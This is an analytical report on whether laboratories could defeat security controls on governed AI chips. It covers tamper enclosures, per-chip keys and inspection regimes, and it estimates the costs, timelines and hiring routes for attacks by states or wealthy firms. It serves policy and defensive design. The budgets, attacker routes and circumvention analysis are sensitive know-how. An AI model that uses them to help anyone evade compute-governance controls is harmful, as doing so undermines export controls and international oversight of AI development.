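The makers' exclusion of physical attacks is reasonable for a guarded data centre. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a full repair would also be expensive, because it means changing the encryption hardware inside the processor. But the exclusion was easy to miss. Goodin found that Nvidia had claimed to protect against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and he counted more than a dozen other organisations that had given confusing or false assurances. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objects that physical access is the very threat these enclaves are supposed to counter.

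A maker may fix flaws that its declared threat model excludes. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* concerns another physical attack that AMD considers out of scope, but the company released updates against it in December 2025. The cost of the repair probably matters as much as the threat model. If the maker of a governed AI chip excluded physical attacks, it would have no commitment to fix the flaws that researchers reported, even though the chip's owner is a likely attacker.

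### Duties to tell governments

When researchers warn a maker about a flaw in confidence, the maker may have to tell a government. Under Chinese rules in force since September 2021, a maker of network products that learns of a flaw in its hardware or software must report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours, whether or not a fix exists. The ministry shares these reports with the police ministry and the national response team. Researchers at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, argued in 2023 that the reports can also reach China's main intelligence service.

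The rules also normally forbid anyone who finds a vulnerability from publishing it before the maker has a fix, and they forbid sharing unpublished details with foreign organisations other than the maker. The best work of Chinese laboratories is therefore less likely to appear at a foreign conference.

On a plain reading, a company selling governed AI chips in China would have to tell the Chinese government about a flaw in the chips' controls within two days. If those controls were meant to limit what Chinese owners could do, the government would learn how they might fail months before the maker could fix the silicon.

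The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on products with digital components, has imposed a narrower duty since 11 September 2026. When a maker learns that attackers are actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. It must also send a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. All three go to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

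The law counts a vulnerability as actively exploited only if a malicious actor has used it in a system without the system owner's permission. A laboratory's successful test would therefore not trigger a report. It seems that an owner defeating the controls on its own AI chips would not trigger one either, because the owner would have permitted it.

### Open challenges or confidential testing?

An open challenge, such as the RP2350 contest, attracts people who don't work for licensed laboratories and can explain their findings publicly. Raspberry Pi held its contest early so that it could fix weaknesses before customers relied on the chip. EUCLEAK also supports involving outsiders, since one researcher found a vulnerability that about 80 confidential evaluations had missed. Outsiders can check the results of an open contest themselves, whereas they have to trust the certifier when a chip is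 certified.

In confidential testing, the attackers get inside information and work through the known attacks systematically, while contestants try whatever interests them. The strongest teams may also stay out of a contest, since a state that could break a valuable chip would not reveal its method for a $20,000 prize.

Publishing the results also helps attackers. When a reader raised this, Eben Upton, Raspberry Pi's chief executive, agreed, and added that the best policy may change as the number of vulnerable devices in use grows. His company could replace a cheap chip fairly quickly, but the maker of an AI chip might have hundreds of thousands of expensive ones in data centres by the time somebody won a challenge to hack it.

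The maker of a governed AI chip would do better to use both methods early. A licensed laboratory could first test the security module with full design information. Before committing to the full processor, the maker could then put the module on a small, cheap test chip and let outsiders attack it in a contest. These test chips would not reproduce the processor's package or sensors, but contestants could afford to destroy dozens of them.

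### How much stays hidden?

The public record understates what the best laboratories can do, because those that do much of the invasive work seldom publish it. All three cases became public because researchers were free to publish, and in two of them the attack needed no work on the die. Small independent teams are less likely to carry out expensive attacks with a focused ion beam (FIB), so the record is probably least complete for invasive work. Karadağ and colleagues cite this gap as a reason to support public research on reverse engineering, because that research is needed to judge what attackers can do.

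Published successes may also lead readers to overestimate how reliably an ordinary laboratory could repeat an attack on a new target, because researchers rarely write up chips they failed to break.

Outsiders cannot measure the gap between what laboratories can do and what they publish, because no certification scheme publishes how many chips each kind of laboratory attacked, how many it broke and how long it took. EUCLEAK shows that a serious flaw can stay out of public view for 14 years, but not how many other flaws have done so. A designer of governed AI chips who finds no published attack on a component therefore has only weak evidence that a well-equipped laboratory could not break it.

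## Would these skills work on a governed AI chip?

None of the invasive attacks described so far targeted an AI accelerator, the kind of chip that trains and runs large AI models, so any answer involves extrapolation. It also depends on what the attacker wants. Reading a key from a small security circuit would be similar to work laboratories have already done on other chips. Altering thousands of accelerators that must keep working afterwards would be much harder.

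### What exists in late 2026

The nearest thing on the market to a governed AI chip is an ordinary Nvidia chip whose owner runs Fleet Intelligence, free software that reports where the chip is and whether anyone has changed its firmware. Nvidia first offered the software to data-centre operators as an optional service, but on 30 November 2026 it said it would require it at "neoclouds" (firms that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will continue to check customers' sites in person. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) adds that Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what happens to a company that refuses.

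The software runs on the server that hosts the GPUs. It collects measurements from each GPU, signed using a certificate stored on the chip, and sends them to Nvidia. Nvidia compares them with the expected values daily or on demand. It supports this signed check only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The software cannot change the server's settings, and Wccftech reports that it has no kill switch. The software can therefore give an auditor evidence about a chip but can't limit how the owner uses the chip.

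Another way to locate a chip is to time its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip sends back a signed response. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply arrives within one millisecond of the challenge being sent must be within 150 km of the server. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News. Ansari rates the method as feasible in the near term and cites an estimate that several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

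Neither method gives a smuggler much reason to hire a laboratory yet, because a chip still works if its owner never installs the software.

The Chip Security Act would direct the US Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congressional leaders plan to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. The Senate Banking Committee's chair endorsed the three bills on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026), but none is law yet.

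Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft would accept facility inspections, company attestations or location signals. A company might therefore comply without adding physical protection to its chips. The US chip industry's trade association called the requirements "potentially infeasible", but Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them.

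Another of the three bills would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. A Chinese laboratory that wanted samples would then have to get them through other countries or from smugglers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged at a Senate hearing that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled into China. The ban would therefore probably make samples scarcer without cutting off the supply.

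Current chips already contain some of the hardware that stronger controls would need. Nvidia's H100 has secure boot, keys fused into it at the factory, and counters that record how many operations it performs. But Nvidia designed its security features for clouds where several customers share hardware. Ansari quotes the research organisation RAND, which wrote in a report that these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack".

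Chips that reliably meter their own use, or switch themselves off when they lack a licence, exist only as designs. Ansari cites an estimate that metering would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

### The flexHEG enclosure

Petrie and colleagues propose the most ambitious design for resisting a hostile owner, a sealed enclosure called the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. Inside it, a second processor called the "guarantee processor" would handle all data and instructions passing between the AI chip and the outside world. It could sign statements about the chip's work, for example that training a model took less than a certain amount of computation. It could also enforce rules, for example by requiring a firmware update every three months and blocking the AI chip if none arrived.

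Petrie and Aarne describe two types of enclosure. A tamper-evident enclosure shows that someone has broken in, which is enough to verify past use because an owner could not tamper with many devices without inspectors noticing. Promises about future use need a tamper-responsive enclosure, which permanently disables the chip before an attacker can extract its keys or bypass its rules. Otherwise, an owner who no longer cared about being caught could break the promise openly.

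Practical requirements limit how strong the enclosure can be. It has to let heat out, fit standard racks and add little to the cost. Petrie and Aarne guess that owners would tolerate an extra 1–2% in typical cases, and perhaps 20% with high-level political support. False alarms also have to be rare. If one enclosure in a thousand wrongly destroyed its chip each year, the owner of 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year. Designers could prevent this by making the sensors less sensitive, but that would also make it easier for intruders to avoid detection.

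FlexHEG would also be open source, so that rival states could check it for backdoors. On the smartcard scale, an attack on it would therefore score no points for knowledge of the design. Publishing the design lets outsiders find flaws early, but the finished device must withstand an attacker who knows exactly how it works.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that if manufacturers built flexHEG into their chips, it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips from leading AI development. Adding it to existing hardware would be quicker, but an attacker might more easily separate the added parts from the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but concede that early versions may compromise on security.

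The published attacks provide little evidence about such an enclosure. Neither the smartcards nor the RP2350 had a powered barrier, so the attackers could open the package without risking the keys. Laboratories that test to FIPS 140 Level 4 have experience attacking such barriers, but mostly with drills, solvents and hand tools.

### How AI accelerators differ from chips that laboratories have attacked

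Most differences favour the defender, but several matter only for certain kinds of attack.

| | Chips in published work | AI accelerators | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process node | 40 nm for the RP2350; mostly 28 nm or older in academic papers | TSMC's 5 nm family for Nvidia's H100 and Blackwell | Defender |
| Die area | About 1 mm² examined on Bochum's 28 nm chip | About 665 mm² for each logic die in Huawei's Ascend 910C | Defender, if the attacker must search the whole die |
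| Transistor count | About 1.5 million logic cells on Bochum's 28 nm chip | 80 billion transistors on the H100 | Defender, if the attacker must search the whole die |
| Memory | On the die, or in a removable module | Stacked inside the package, beside the logic die | Defender |
| Cooling | Little or none | Hundreds of watts of heat to remove | Defender, if the chip must run at full load |
| Price per sample | $1.10 for an RP2350 | Tens of thousands of dollars | Defender, though much less against a state |
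| Use after the attack | Usually short, or none | Months or years at full speed, if the aim is to remove a control | Defender |
| Protection against physical attack | Shields and sensors on smartcards | Very little on current chips | Attacker |

The process node is a weaker barrier to invasive attacks than academic research suggests. The contract laboratory Msscorps advertises circuit edit on 5 nm chips, and teardown firms already image finer features.

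Stacked memory makes data harder to intercept, because it has no slot where an attacker could insert a circuit board as the TEE.fail researchers did. The stacks also make the package harder to open without damage. The risk of damage matters less to an attacker who only wants a key from the logic die and doesn't need the memory to keep working.

The price of the chips mostly deters small teams. If an accelerator costs $30,000, a team that ruined 20 of them while learning would lose $600,000, about as much as a high-end FIB might cost. A state could easily afford that, and the owner of a large data centre would already have the chips.

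The most important difference is whether the chip has to work afterwards. IOActive destroyed each RP2350 whose keys it read, which did not matter because it only wanted the keys. An owner who wants to remove a limit on an AI chip also needs its computing power, so the altered chip has to survive being opened and edited, go back under a cooler and run reliably for years.

### A small target on a large chip

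An attacker doesn't need to understand all 80 billion transistors if the control circuit is small and easy to find. In Petrie's off-switch design, each security block has fewer than 40,000 transistors, about one two-millionth of an H100. A whole guarantee processor would be larger, but Cellixsoft's five-week netlist job suggests that a circuit of a few hundred thousand cells would be manageable if the attacker had clean images of every layer.

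The guarantee processor could also be a separate chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest replacing a component already on the accelerator's board, such as its network controller. This chip would not need the newest manufacturing process. If its designers chose 28 or 40 nm to save money, it would be within the range that laboratories have already reverse-engineered. It would probably also be cheaper and run cooler than the accelerator. Most of the advantages in the table would then disappear, and the defence would depend on the enclosure and the separate chip's own protections.

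Putting the guarantee processor on the main die makes its signals harder to alter, because they never leave the silicon. But the accelerator's manufacturer then has to cooperate, and outsiders may find the design harder to audit.

Petrie's off-switches use thousands of blocks, so an attacker has no single target. According to Ansari, 10,000 blocks would take up less than 1% of an H100. If an attacker had to disable 9,000 blocks and each edit took ten minutes, one chip would take 1,500 hours of machine time, or about two months.

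However, the blocks are spread across the chip with no protective boundary around them. Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for glitch detectors and protection against side-channel analysis. An enclosure lets designers put such defences in one place, but if the guarantee processor inside it fails, nothing else enforces the rules.

### The time needed to alter thousands of chips

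IOActive estimated that, once it had developed its attack on the RP2350, each additional chip would take one to two days. No comparable figure is available for an AI accelerator, but the RP2350 estimate shows how the work grows with the number of chips. The table assumes that each machine handles one chip at a time and runs every day of the year.

| Chips | Tool-days | Tool-years | Time with 30 machines |
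|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000–2,000 | 2.7–5.5 | 1–2 months |
| 10,000 | 10,000–20,000 | 27–55 | 11–22 months |
| 100,000 | 100,000–200,000 | 274–548 | 9–18 years |

The likely cost only partly supports Ansari's argument that laboratory attacks do not scale. Attacking 10,000 chips would take 10,000 to 20,000 eight-hour days of FIB work, which would cost about $29–58 million at the university rental rate that IOActive quoted for a FIB with an operator. The chips themselves would be worth $300 million at $30,000 each. A state that badly wanted the computing power could afford to pay for the attacks.

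The real cost could be far higher, because IOActive's attack only had to read the memory of a 40 nm chip, and it destroyed the chip. Editing an accelerator without breaking it would probably take longer, and some chips would not survive. If each chip took ten times as long, the machine time would cost about $290–580 million, as much as the chips or more.

Time is a more reliable obstacle than money. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* gives the example of a leading developer using more than 100,000 H100s. An attacker with 100 machines would still need 2.7 to 5.5 years to alter that many chips. Petrie and Aarne cite Epoch AI figures showing that a generation of chips stops being useful for leading AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor appears. Many of the chips could therefore be out of date before the attacker finished.

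### Why each chip needs its own keys

These estimates assume that the attacker has to repeat the work on every chip. If all the chips share a secret that is enough to defeat their controls, the attacker has to extract it only once. An attack like IOActive's would then take one to two weeks of development and a day or two in the laboratory, instead of 27 to 55 tool-years.

If each chip has its own key, a successful extraction compromises only one chip. If the method destroys the chip, the attacker can imitate an accelerator but loses the real one. A verifier who learns of the theft can cancel that key without affecting other owners. A registry could also reveal the theft, for example if a chip that its owner had reported as broken kept signing statements.

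The verifier must also be able to tell which hardware did the work. The TEE.fail team found that Nvidia's attestation reports did not show this, a flaw that unique keys would not have fixed.

The same rule applies to every secret that would weaken other chips if disclosed, including firmware keys and factory test passwords. Licensing can avoid this problem because the chip can check licences with a public key, as in Petrie's off-switch design.

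Unique keys also create work for the manufacturer. If the factory generates them, a thief who copies its records gets every key without opening any chips. If each chip generates its own key, the factory needs to record only the public half.

Unique keys force an attacker to repeat the attack on every chip, but this is a major obstacle only if each repetition is slow or expensive. An attack that took ten minutes per chip and did no damage could be used on 10,000 chips in about 70 days with one set of equipment running continuously. The maker therefore also has to protect against cheap fault-injection and side-channel attacks, which usually leave the chip working.

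### Three tiers of attacker

Ansari argues that designers should stop treating a chip as either tamper-proof or not, and should set a standard for each kind of attacker.

| Attacker | Realistic attacks | Proposed standard |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial companies | Weak firmware checks, disguised workloads, errors in licence logic | Evasion costs more than compliance |
| Well-funded private groups in permissive jurisdictions | Side-channel analysis and voltage glitches on selected chips | Evasion costs more than compliance |
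| States with failure-analysis laboratories | Circuit edit, microprobing, full reverse engineering | Inspectors can detect tampering |

The standard for states is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which monitors nuclear material and tries to detect cheating. Inspectors would look for physical damage, cut some chips open to examine their cross-sections, and check the chips they found against a registry. Ansari worries more about a state corrupting the supply chain, because a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture could affect a whole production run.

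Detection works well against attacks that must alter many chips. If a state had altered 10% of its chips, an inspector who examined 29 chosen at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If it had altered only 1%, the inspector would need to examine about 300. Cutting up that many would destroy $9 million of hardware at $30,000 per chip, which a treaty organisation might find acceptable. These figures assume that inspectors recognise every altered chip they examine, but the Bochum team missed three of 40 changes even with the original design files.

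The distinction between private groups and states is less convincing, because IOActive, a private consultancy, used a FIB to read the RP2350's keys, and commercial laboratories sell circuit edit on advanced chips. Designers should therefore expect some invasive attacks from private groups too.

The cost standard also depends on what a company must do to comply. A company that only has to buy a licence will compare the price of an attack with the licence fee. If export controls bar a company from using the chips at all, complying means giving up all of the chips' computing power, so the company would have reason to spend far more on an attack.

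### When inspectors cannot reach the chips

Tamper evidence works only if somebody inspects the chip. A broken seal on a smuggled chip does not help a regulator who does not know where the chip is. A government could also refuse access to a military data centre or expel the inspectors. Ansari acknowledges that the IAEA works with the consent of the states it inspects and cannot disable their facilities. Requiring that tampering be detectable is therefore a reasonable standard for a treaty whose members admit inspectors, but a poor one for enforcing export controls on a hostile government.

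Without inspectors, the chip has to enforce the rules itself. One way is a licence that expires, because a regulator can withhold the renewal without visiting the site. Suppose a state openly broke an agreement covering 10,000 chips whose licences ran for another three months. At one to two days per chip, it would need about 110 to 220 machines to alter them all before the licences expired. With 30 machines, the last chips would stay blocked for about 8 to 19 months. Other governments could use the delay to respond, unless the state had already found and secretly prepared a faster attack.

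Missing reports would also be a warning, although an ambiguous one, because chips stop reporting when they fail, lose their connection or sit in storage. An owner could blame any of these for a while, and a regulator without access could not check the claim.

An enclosure that destroys keys or disables the chip when it detects tampering protects against an owner who openly stops complying, which is why Petrie and Aarne require one for promises about future use. But it has to meet a much higher standard than a seal that only shows damage, because the attacker can practise. A state with tens of thousands of chips could destroy hundreds of them while its laboratory learned how the sensors behave. No published test shows that an enclosure suitable for an AI accelerator can defeat an attacker who has practised in this way.

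Chips that enforce rules without inspectors also face political resistance. Whoever controls the licences can shut down another country's computing, and Ansari expects many states to refuse to give a foreign government that power. Petrie and colleagues propose letting a group of states control the rules jointly. A country that objected to foreign control might still decline to buy the chips, and its laboratories would then have no governed chips to attack.

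## Could a state or a wealthy firm hire or recruit these laboratories?

A state or a wealthy firm could probably hire or recruit these laboratories, although a large state would need them much less than a small state or a wealthy firm would. The law does little to stop a laboratory from taking a chip apart, and US law exempts much of the work done for the government. The cost is modest compared with the value of the chips. The hardest part would be finding a small group of people who have broken well-defended chips before and are willing to do it for the state or firm hiring them.

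### What the law forbids

Taking a chip apart to study it is legal in the United States, as it is in China. The American law on chip layouts, reproduced in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Protection of Semiconductor Chip Products*, allows anyone to copy a layout solely to teach, analyse or evaluate it. Protection lasts ten years and does not cover ideas. A maker who proved unlawful copying could claim either its losses and the copier's profits or up to $250,000 in statutory damages, which is less than ten AI accelerators cost.

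Trade-secret law is stricter about how the attacker gets information. Under the U.S. Code (2021), reverse engineering is a lawful way to learn a secret, but bribery, misrepresentation and persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy are not. A company may therefore hire a smartcard evaluator for general skill and buy chips for the evaluator to attack, but it may not ask for source code the evaluator saw while testing the same chip for its maker. This would be hard to police, because an evaluator who has already tested the chip will remember where its sensors are.

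If a laboratory has tested a governed AI chip, its secrecy agreement with the maker should also stop it from using the maker's documents for another customer. A laboratory that has never worked for the maker has no such duty. Licences do little to restrict whom a laboratory works for, since the Joint Interpretation Library's minimum requirements for smartcard laboratories cover only skills and equipment. Most laboratories probably fear losing their chip-maker customers more than losing a lawsuit.

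Anti-circumvention law might also apply. Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, or selling a service designed mainly for that purpose. A chip's firmware is presumably copyrighted, so defeating secure boot to reach it could break the law. Removing a limit on how many operations the chip performs is a less obvious violation, because the limit restricts the use of hardware.

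The law has exceptions for interoperability, encryption research and security testing, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*. Security testing needs the permission of the computer's owner, which the owner of a governed chip could easily give. But the tester must act in good faith to investigate or correct a flaw, so an owner who wanted to exploit the flaw would not qualify.

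Export rules can restrict a person's work as well as shipments of goods. Under eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*, Americans need a licence for any contract, service or job that they know may help military-intelligence users in China, Russia, Venezuela and several other countries. The government normally refuses such licences, and without one an American FIB operator could not lawfully join a laboratory they knew was working for Chinese military intelligence.

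But this rule does not cover a Dutch or Taiwanese operator, or an American who believes the employer is an ordinary company. *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), from the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS), proposed extending the rule to more military and intelligence customers. The text in force in August 2026 did not include that extension.

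These laws give a chip maker very little protection when the laboratory's own government wants the attack. Section 1201 exempts lawfully authorised investigative and intelligence work by US federal, state and local governments and their contractors. The export rule exempts US government employees and contractor support staff on authorised programmes.

Governments can also make exceptions specifically for chip analysis. In its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), BIS warns that using Huawei's Ascend chips risks breaking US export controls, but promises not to take action against anyone who obtains one solely for technical analysis, including destructive testing.

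### Six routes

The times and costs below are rough estimates, based mainly on the jobs and laboratories already described.

| Route | Who could use it | Time | Cost | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open contract | The chip's maker, or a government in its own country | Weeks to months | $100,000 to a few million dollars | The laboratory, but rarely the public |
| Disguised or divided contracts | A company or foreign state with its own experts | Six months to two years | A few million dollars | Each supplier sees only its own part |
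| Buying a laboratory | A wealthy company, or a state acting through one | One to two years | Around $10 million for a small consultancy; over $100 million for a large contract laboratory | Staff, customers and often regulators |
| Hiring staff | Any rich employer | Six months to two years | A few million dollars a year | Former colleagues |
| Compelling a laboratory | The state where it operates | Weeks to obtain an order, then months of work | Mostly the cost of the work | Possibly nobody outside it |
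| Building a laboratory | A state or a wealthy company | 18 months for imaging; several years for a full attack team | $13 million or more | Equipment suppliers and recruits |

### An open contract

Police forces have bought a similar service for years. In 2016 the FBI sought a court order to make Apple help open a locked iPhone that had belonged to one of the San Bernardino shooters. It later paid an outside company $900,000 to unlock it, according to Courthouse News. Fortune (2016) reported that the FBI could use the technique on other phones of the same model.

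A judge allowed the FBI to keep secret the name and price of the company that unlocked the San Bernardino terrorist's iPhone, Digital Trends reported. Many people assumed it was Cellebrite, an Israeli supplier of phone-unlocking tools. Schneier (2021), in *Details on the Unlocking of the San Bernardino Terrorist's iPhone*, drew attention to a Washington Post article that identified the company, after about five years of secrecy, as Azimuth Security, an Australian firm.

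Other purchases are much easier to see. Statewatch's *EU and UK spent millions on Israeli phone cracking tech despite risks* (2026) found more than 150 public contracts for Cellebrite products in Europe since 2023, worth €69 million in total. Cellebrite has 5,300 law-enforcement customers in about 100 countries. *ICE Quietly Splurges Cash on Phone-Hacking Tech* (Neal, 2026) reports that the US immigration agency ICE has set aside $96 million for Cellebrite over five years, up from $35.5 million in its 2019 deal.

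These purchases show that government agencies routinely pay private companies to break security, sometimes secretly. But phone unlocking is only a partial precedent for attacks on AI chips. Azimuth's method exploited a software flaw reached through the phone's charging port, so nobody had to open the chip. Cellebrite can also spread its development costs over thousands of customers who need to unlock the same phones. Few people would need to defeat a particular governed AI chip, so the first customer might have to pay for the whole attack.

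A licensed smartcard laboratory would probably turn away a foreign customer who openly asked it to defeat an export control. Consultancies that already attack chips without the maker's consent might be more willing to consider the request, though they also sell services to chip makers. A government that wanted to use a laboratory in its own country would usually find an open contract simplest.

### Hiding the purpose or dividing the work

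A customer could order images from a teardown firm and a netlist from a reverse-engineering company, then rent a FIB to edit the circuit. The customer could plausibly say the images and netlist were for patent analysis. The circuit edit would be harder to explain without the designer's layout file, although by then the customer might have reconstructed part of the layout from the images.

Lying to a laboratory about the purpose of the work could break the contract, but trade-secret law would be less of a problem if the laboratory only analysed a chip the customer had bought. Lying to the chip maker to get the design documents would be a much greater legal risk.

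A customer who divides the work among several suppliers doesn't have to buy the machines, but still needs experts who understand the whole attack. These experts have to check each supplier's work without explaining what it is for. If the netlist contains an error, they may not notice until the FIB operator has ruined several chips. The chip's maker could make this route harder by showing laboratories what its security module looks like and asking them to report suspicious orders.

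### Buying a laboratory

Companies sometimes buy large laboratories, as SGS did with Brightsight in 2021. A buyer gets trained staff and working machines much sooner than it could assemble them itself. It may also get an archive of confidential evaluations, although it would still have to honour the secrecy agreements.

Buying a licensed laboratory for a secret attack is poor value. Foreign-investment regulators may block the sale, chip makers may stop using the laboratory, and evaluators may resign if they dislike the new work. Buying a small consultancy with no licence would attract less attention, and a dozen good people could be enough to carry out the attack. The buyer would then worry mainly about keeping those people after the sale.

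### Hiring the staff

The best-known case of a foreign state recruiting American security specialists involved hacking rather than a chip laboratory. In 2016 DarkMatter, a company in the United Arab Emirates, took over Project Raven, a government surveillance programme whose staff included former US intelligence personnel. Reuters exposed the programme in 2019. In 2021, three former members of the US intelligence community or military agreed to pay almost $1.7 million to settle US criminal charges that they had broken computer-fraud law and provided defence services without the export licence the State Department required.

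DarkMatter is a close precedent for this kind of recruitment. A wealthy state with too few specialists hired people trained by another government, and the United States took legal action against some of them only years later. The technical work was different, because a hacker can start with a computer, while a chip specialist also needs expensive instruments and a supply of samples. Recruits from a private smartcard laboratory might face weaker legal restrictions than former intelligence staff.

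Pay-TV companies recruited people who attacked chips. Christopher Tarnovsky worked for the pay-TV technology company NDS before he broke the Infineon security chip in 2010. According to SC Magazine, he testified that the publisher HarperCollins, which like NDS belonged to the media group News Corporation, had paid him regularly for ten years. He also admitted receiving $20,000 hidden in electronic devices.

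NDS's rival NagraStar recruited from the same circles. Its chief executive testified that the company was paying a Canadian pirate, Ron Ereiser, to set up an anti-piracy laboratory, according to Next TV's *Jury Mulls Value of Satellite Pirates' Booty*. An employer with a respectable reason for the work can evidently attract such people, and its payroll records might not show whom they really work for.

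### Compelling a domestic laboratory

Only a state can openly compel a laboratory to help, and its options depend on local law. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work. That duty presumably extends to foreign-owned laboratories in China, such as Brightsight's in Beijing and Shanghai. Under the Defense Production Act, the US government can require companies to prioritise defence contracts.

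Forcing a company to help can take longer than paying for help, as the FBI's dispute with Apple showed. It is also hard to force people to solve a research problem. An unwilling evaluator could work slowly or report that an attack had failed, and officials would struggle to tell whether the evaluator had tried. A state would probably get better results if it offered money and secrecy and used the law mainly to stop the laboratory from telling the chip maker.

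### Building a laboratory

A company with its own laboratory doesn't need an outside firm's consent. SemiAnalysis took 18 months to build its teardown laboratory in Oregon, but building a team that could also attack running chips would take longer. Suppliers would notice an order for several electron microscopes and focused ion beam machines, although universities and chip factories buy the same equipment.

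NDS is the closest precedent for a company using its own laboratory against other companies' chips. Engineers at its laboratory in Haifa, Israel, reverse-engineered rivals' smartcards. The French broadcaster Canal+ sued in 2002, alleging that NDS had broken Canal+'s cards and helped pirates get the code. Canal+ later dropped the case as part of a deal in which News Corporation bought an Italian pay-TV business from Canal+'s parent company.

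EchoStar, an American satellite-TV operator, and NagraStar brought a similar case in 2003. EchoStar sought up to $2 billion, according to Next TV's *EchoStar Pays NDS $18.9M To Resolve Hacking Litigation*. NDS's engineers confirmed at trial that they had reverse-engineered satellite-TV cards, but denied leaking what they learned.

In May 2008 the jury found NDS liable on two counts but set actual damages at $45.69 for each, the cost of one smartcard. Next TV's *EchoStar Wins Piracy Case* puts the alternative statutory damages at $1,500, while Advanced Television's *NDS v Nagrastar, nominal damages* (2008) puts them at $1,000 and says the award related to a single incident with a test card.

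The court also barred NDS from compromising EchoStar's security system. An appeals court upheld the finding against NDS but ordered that it receive $17.9 million in legal fees, according to the U.S. District Court's *Amended Final Judgment*. EchoStar eventually paid NDS $18.9 million.

The verdict doesn't prove that NDS caused the wave of piracy, and information about hacking EchoStar's system had circulated online since 1996. But the case shows how little a chip maker may recover even when it wins on some counts. The chip maker would have to prove who leaked the method and how much harm the leak caused. The owner of a governed AI chip could avoid much of this legal risk by keeping the method secret.

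EchoStar's remedy was to replace more than nine million smartcards, which cost $93 million, or about $10 each. The same remedy would be far less affordable for AI chips, since replacing 100,000 accelerators at $30,000 each would cost $3 billion.

### A minimum team and budget

Published attacks suggest that a team can be small. Two people at Ledger's laboratory broke the TROPIC01 security chip with help from its maker. IOActive listed five people for its attack on the RP2350's antifuses. Both teams worked at companies that already had the necessary experience and could get access to equipment.

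The estimate below compares a five-person team that rents most of its equipment with a more independent laboratory of twelve people. The laboratory has two sample-preparation technicians, two imaging and netlist specialists, two FIB operators, three evaluators, a chip designer, a cryptographer and a programmer.

| Item | Rented equipment, one year | Own laboratory, two years |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, at $250,000 each per year | 5 people: $1.25 million | 12 people: $6 million |
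| Netlist jobs, at Cellixsoft's $110,000 | 1 job: $0.11 million | 10 jobs: $1.1 million |
| FIB | 500 hours with staff assistance: $0.18 million | 2 machines at $600,000: $1.2 million |
| Electron microscopes | Included in the netlist job | 2 machines: $0.9 million |
| Attack benches | Laser: $0.15 million | Laser, probing and side-channel analysis: $0.55 million |
| Sample chips, at $30,000 | 20 chips: $0.6 million | 50 chips: $1.5 million |
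| Rooms, preparation tools and running costs | Covered by suppliers | $2 million |
| Total | About $2.3 million | About $13 million |

The staff cost is an assumption, but it is probably generous, because the four large contract laboratories in Taiwan and China earn only about $80,000–165,000 in revenue per employee. The estimated cost of rooms, preparation tools and running the laboratory is the least certain figure. A FIB system suitable for the newest chips might cost several million dollars, which would raise the larger total considerably.

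Both budgets cover an attempt to develop an attack, and the attempt could fail. They are most realistic for extracting a key from a small security module. Altering thousands of accelerators would cost far more. If the larger laboratory needed four years and twice as many people, its staff would cost $24 million and the total would rise to about $31 million, not counting any increase in other running costs. That is still only about a tenth of the price of 10,000 accelerators.

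Such a project would be much larger than ordinary commercial testing. According to SGS (2022), Brightsight's 200 employees completed more than 700 projects a year, so each project took an average of about 15 weeks of one employee's time. The twelve-person laboratory would put more than 80 times as much labour into a single target.

### Are skilled people the bottleneck?

Skilled people are probably harder for a wealthy company to get than money or equipment. It could find the money and buy most of the equipment within a year or two, but it couldn't train an evaluator that quickly, and the people it needs already work for a fairly small number of employers. The Joint Interpretation Library also requires evaluators to be able to find components on a chip using failure analysis, so that they can judge whether an attacker could manage without design data. That skill is especially useful to outsiders,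 who may not have the design data.

Contract laboratories and reverse-engineering firms employ many people with some of the necessary experience. Most have never attacked a defended chip, but a team needs only a few people who have. The main shortage is therefore of experienced leaders. If one or two leaders refused to join or left halfway through, a company could lose a year even with the rest of the team in place.

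The opposing view is that states already have enough specialists and don't need private laboratories. Karadağ and colleagues name government agencies and defence contractors among the main users of hardware reverse engineering. The view is plausible for the United States and China, which have large chip industries and intelligence services. But governments rarely publish their staff numbers or results, so the public can't check how good their laboratories are.

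The San Bernardino case is some evidence that a state cannot always use its own experts. The FBI belonged to one of the world's best-resourced governments and still bought an attack from a small foreign company. Intelligence agencies may have had no method for that phone, or they may have had one and refused to share it, but either way the FBI had to look elsewhere.

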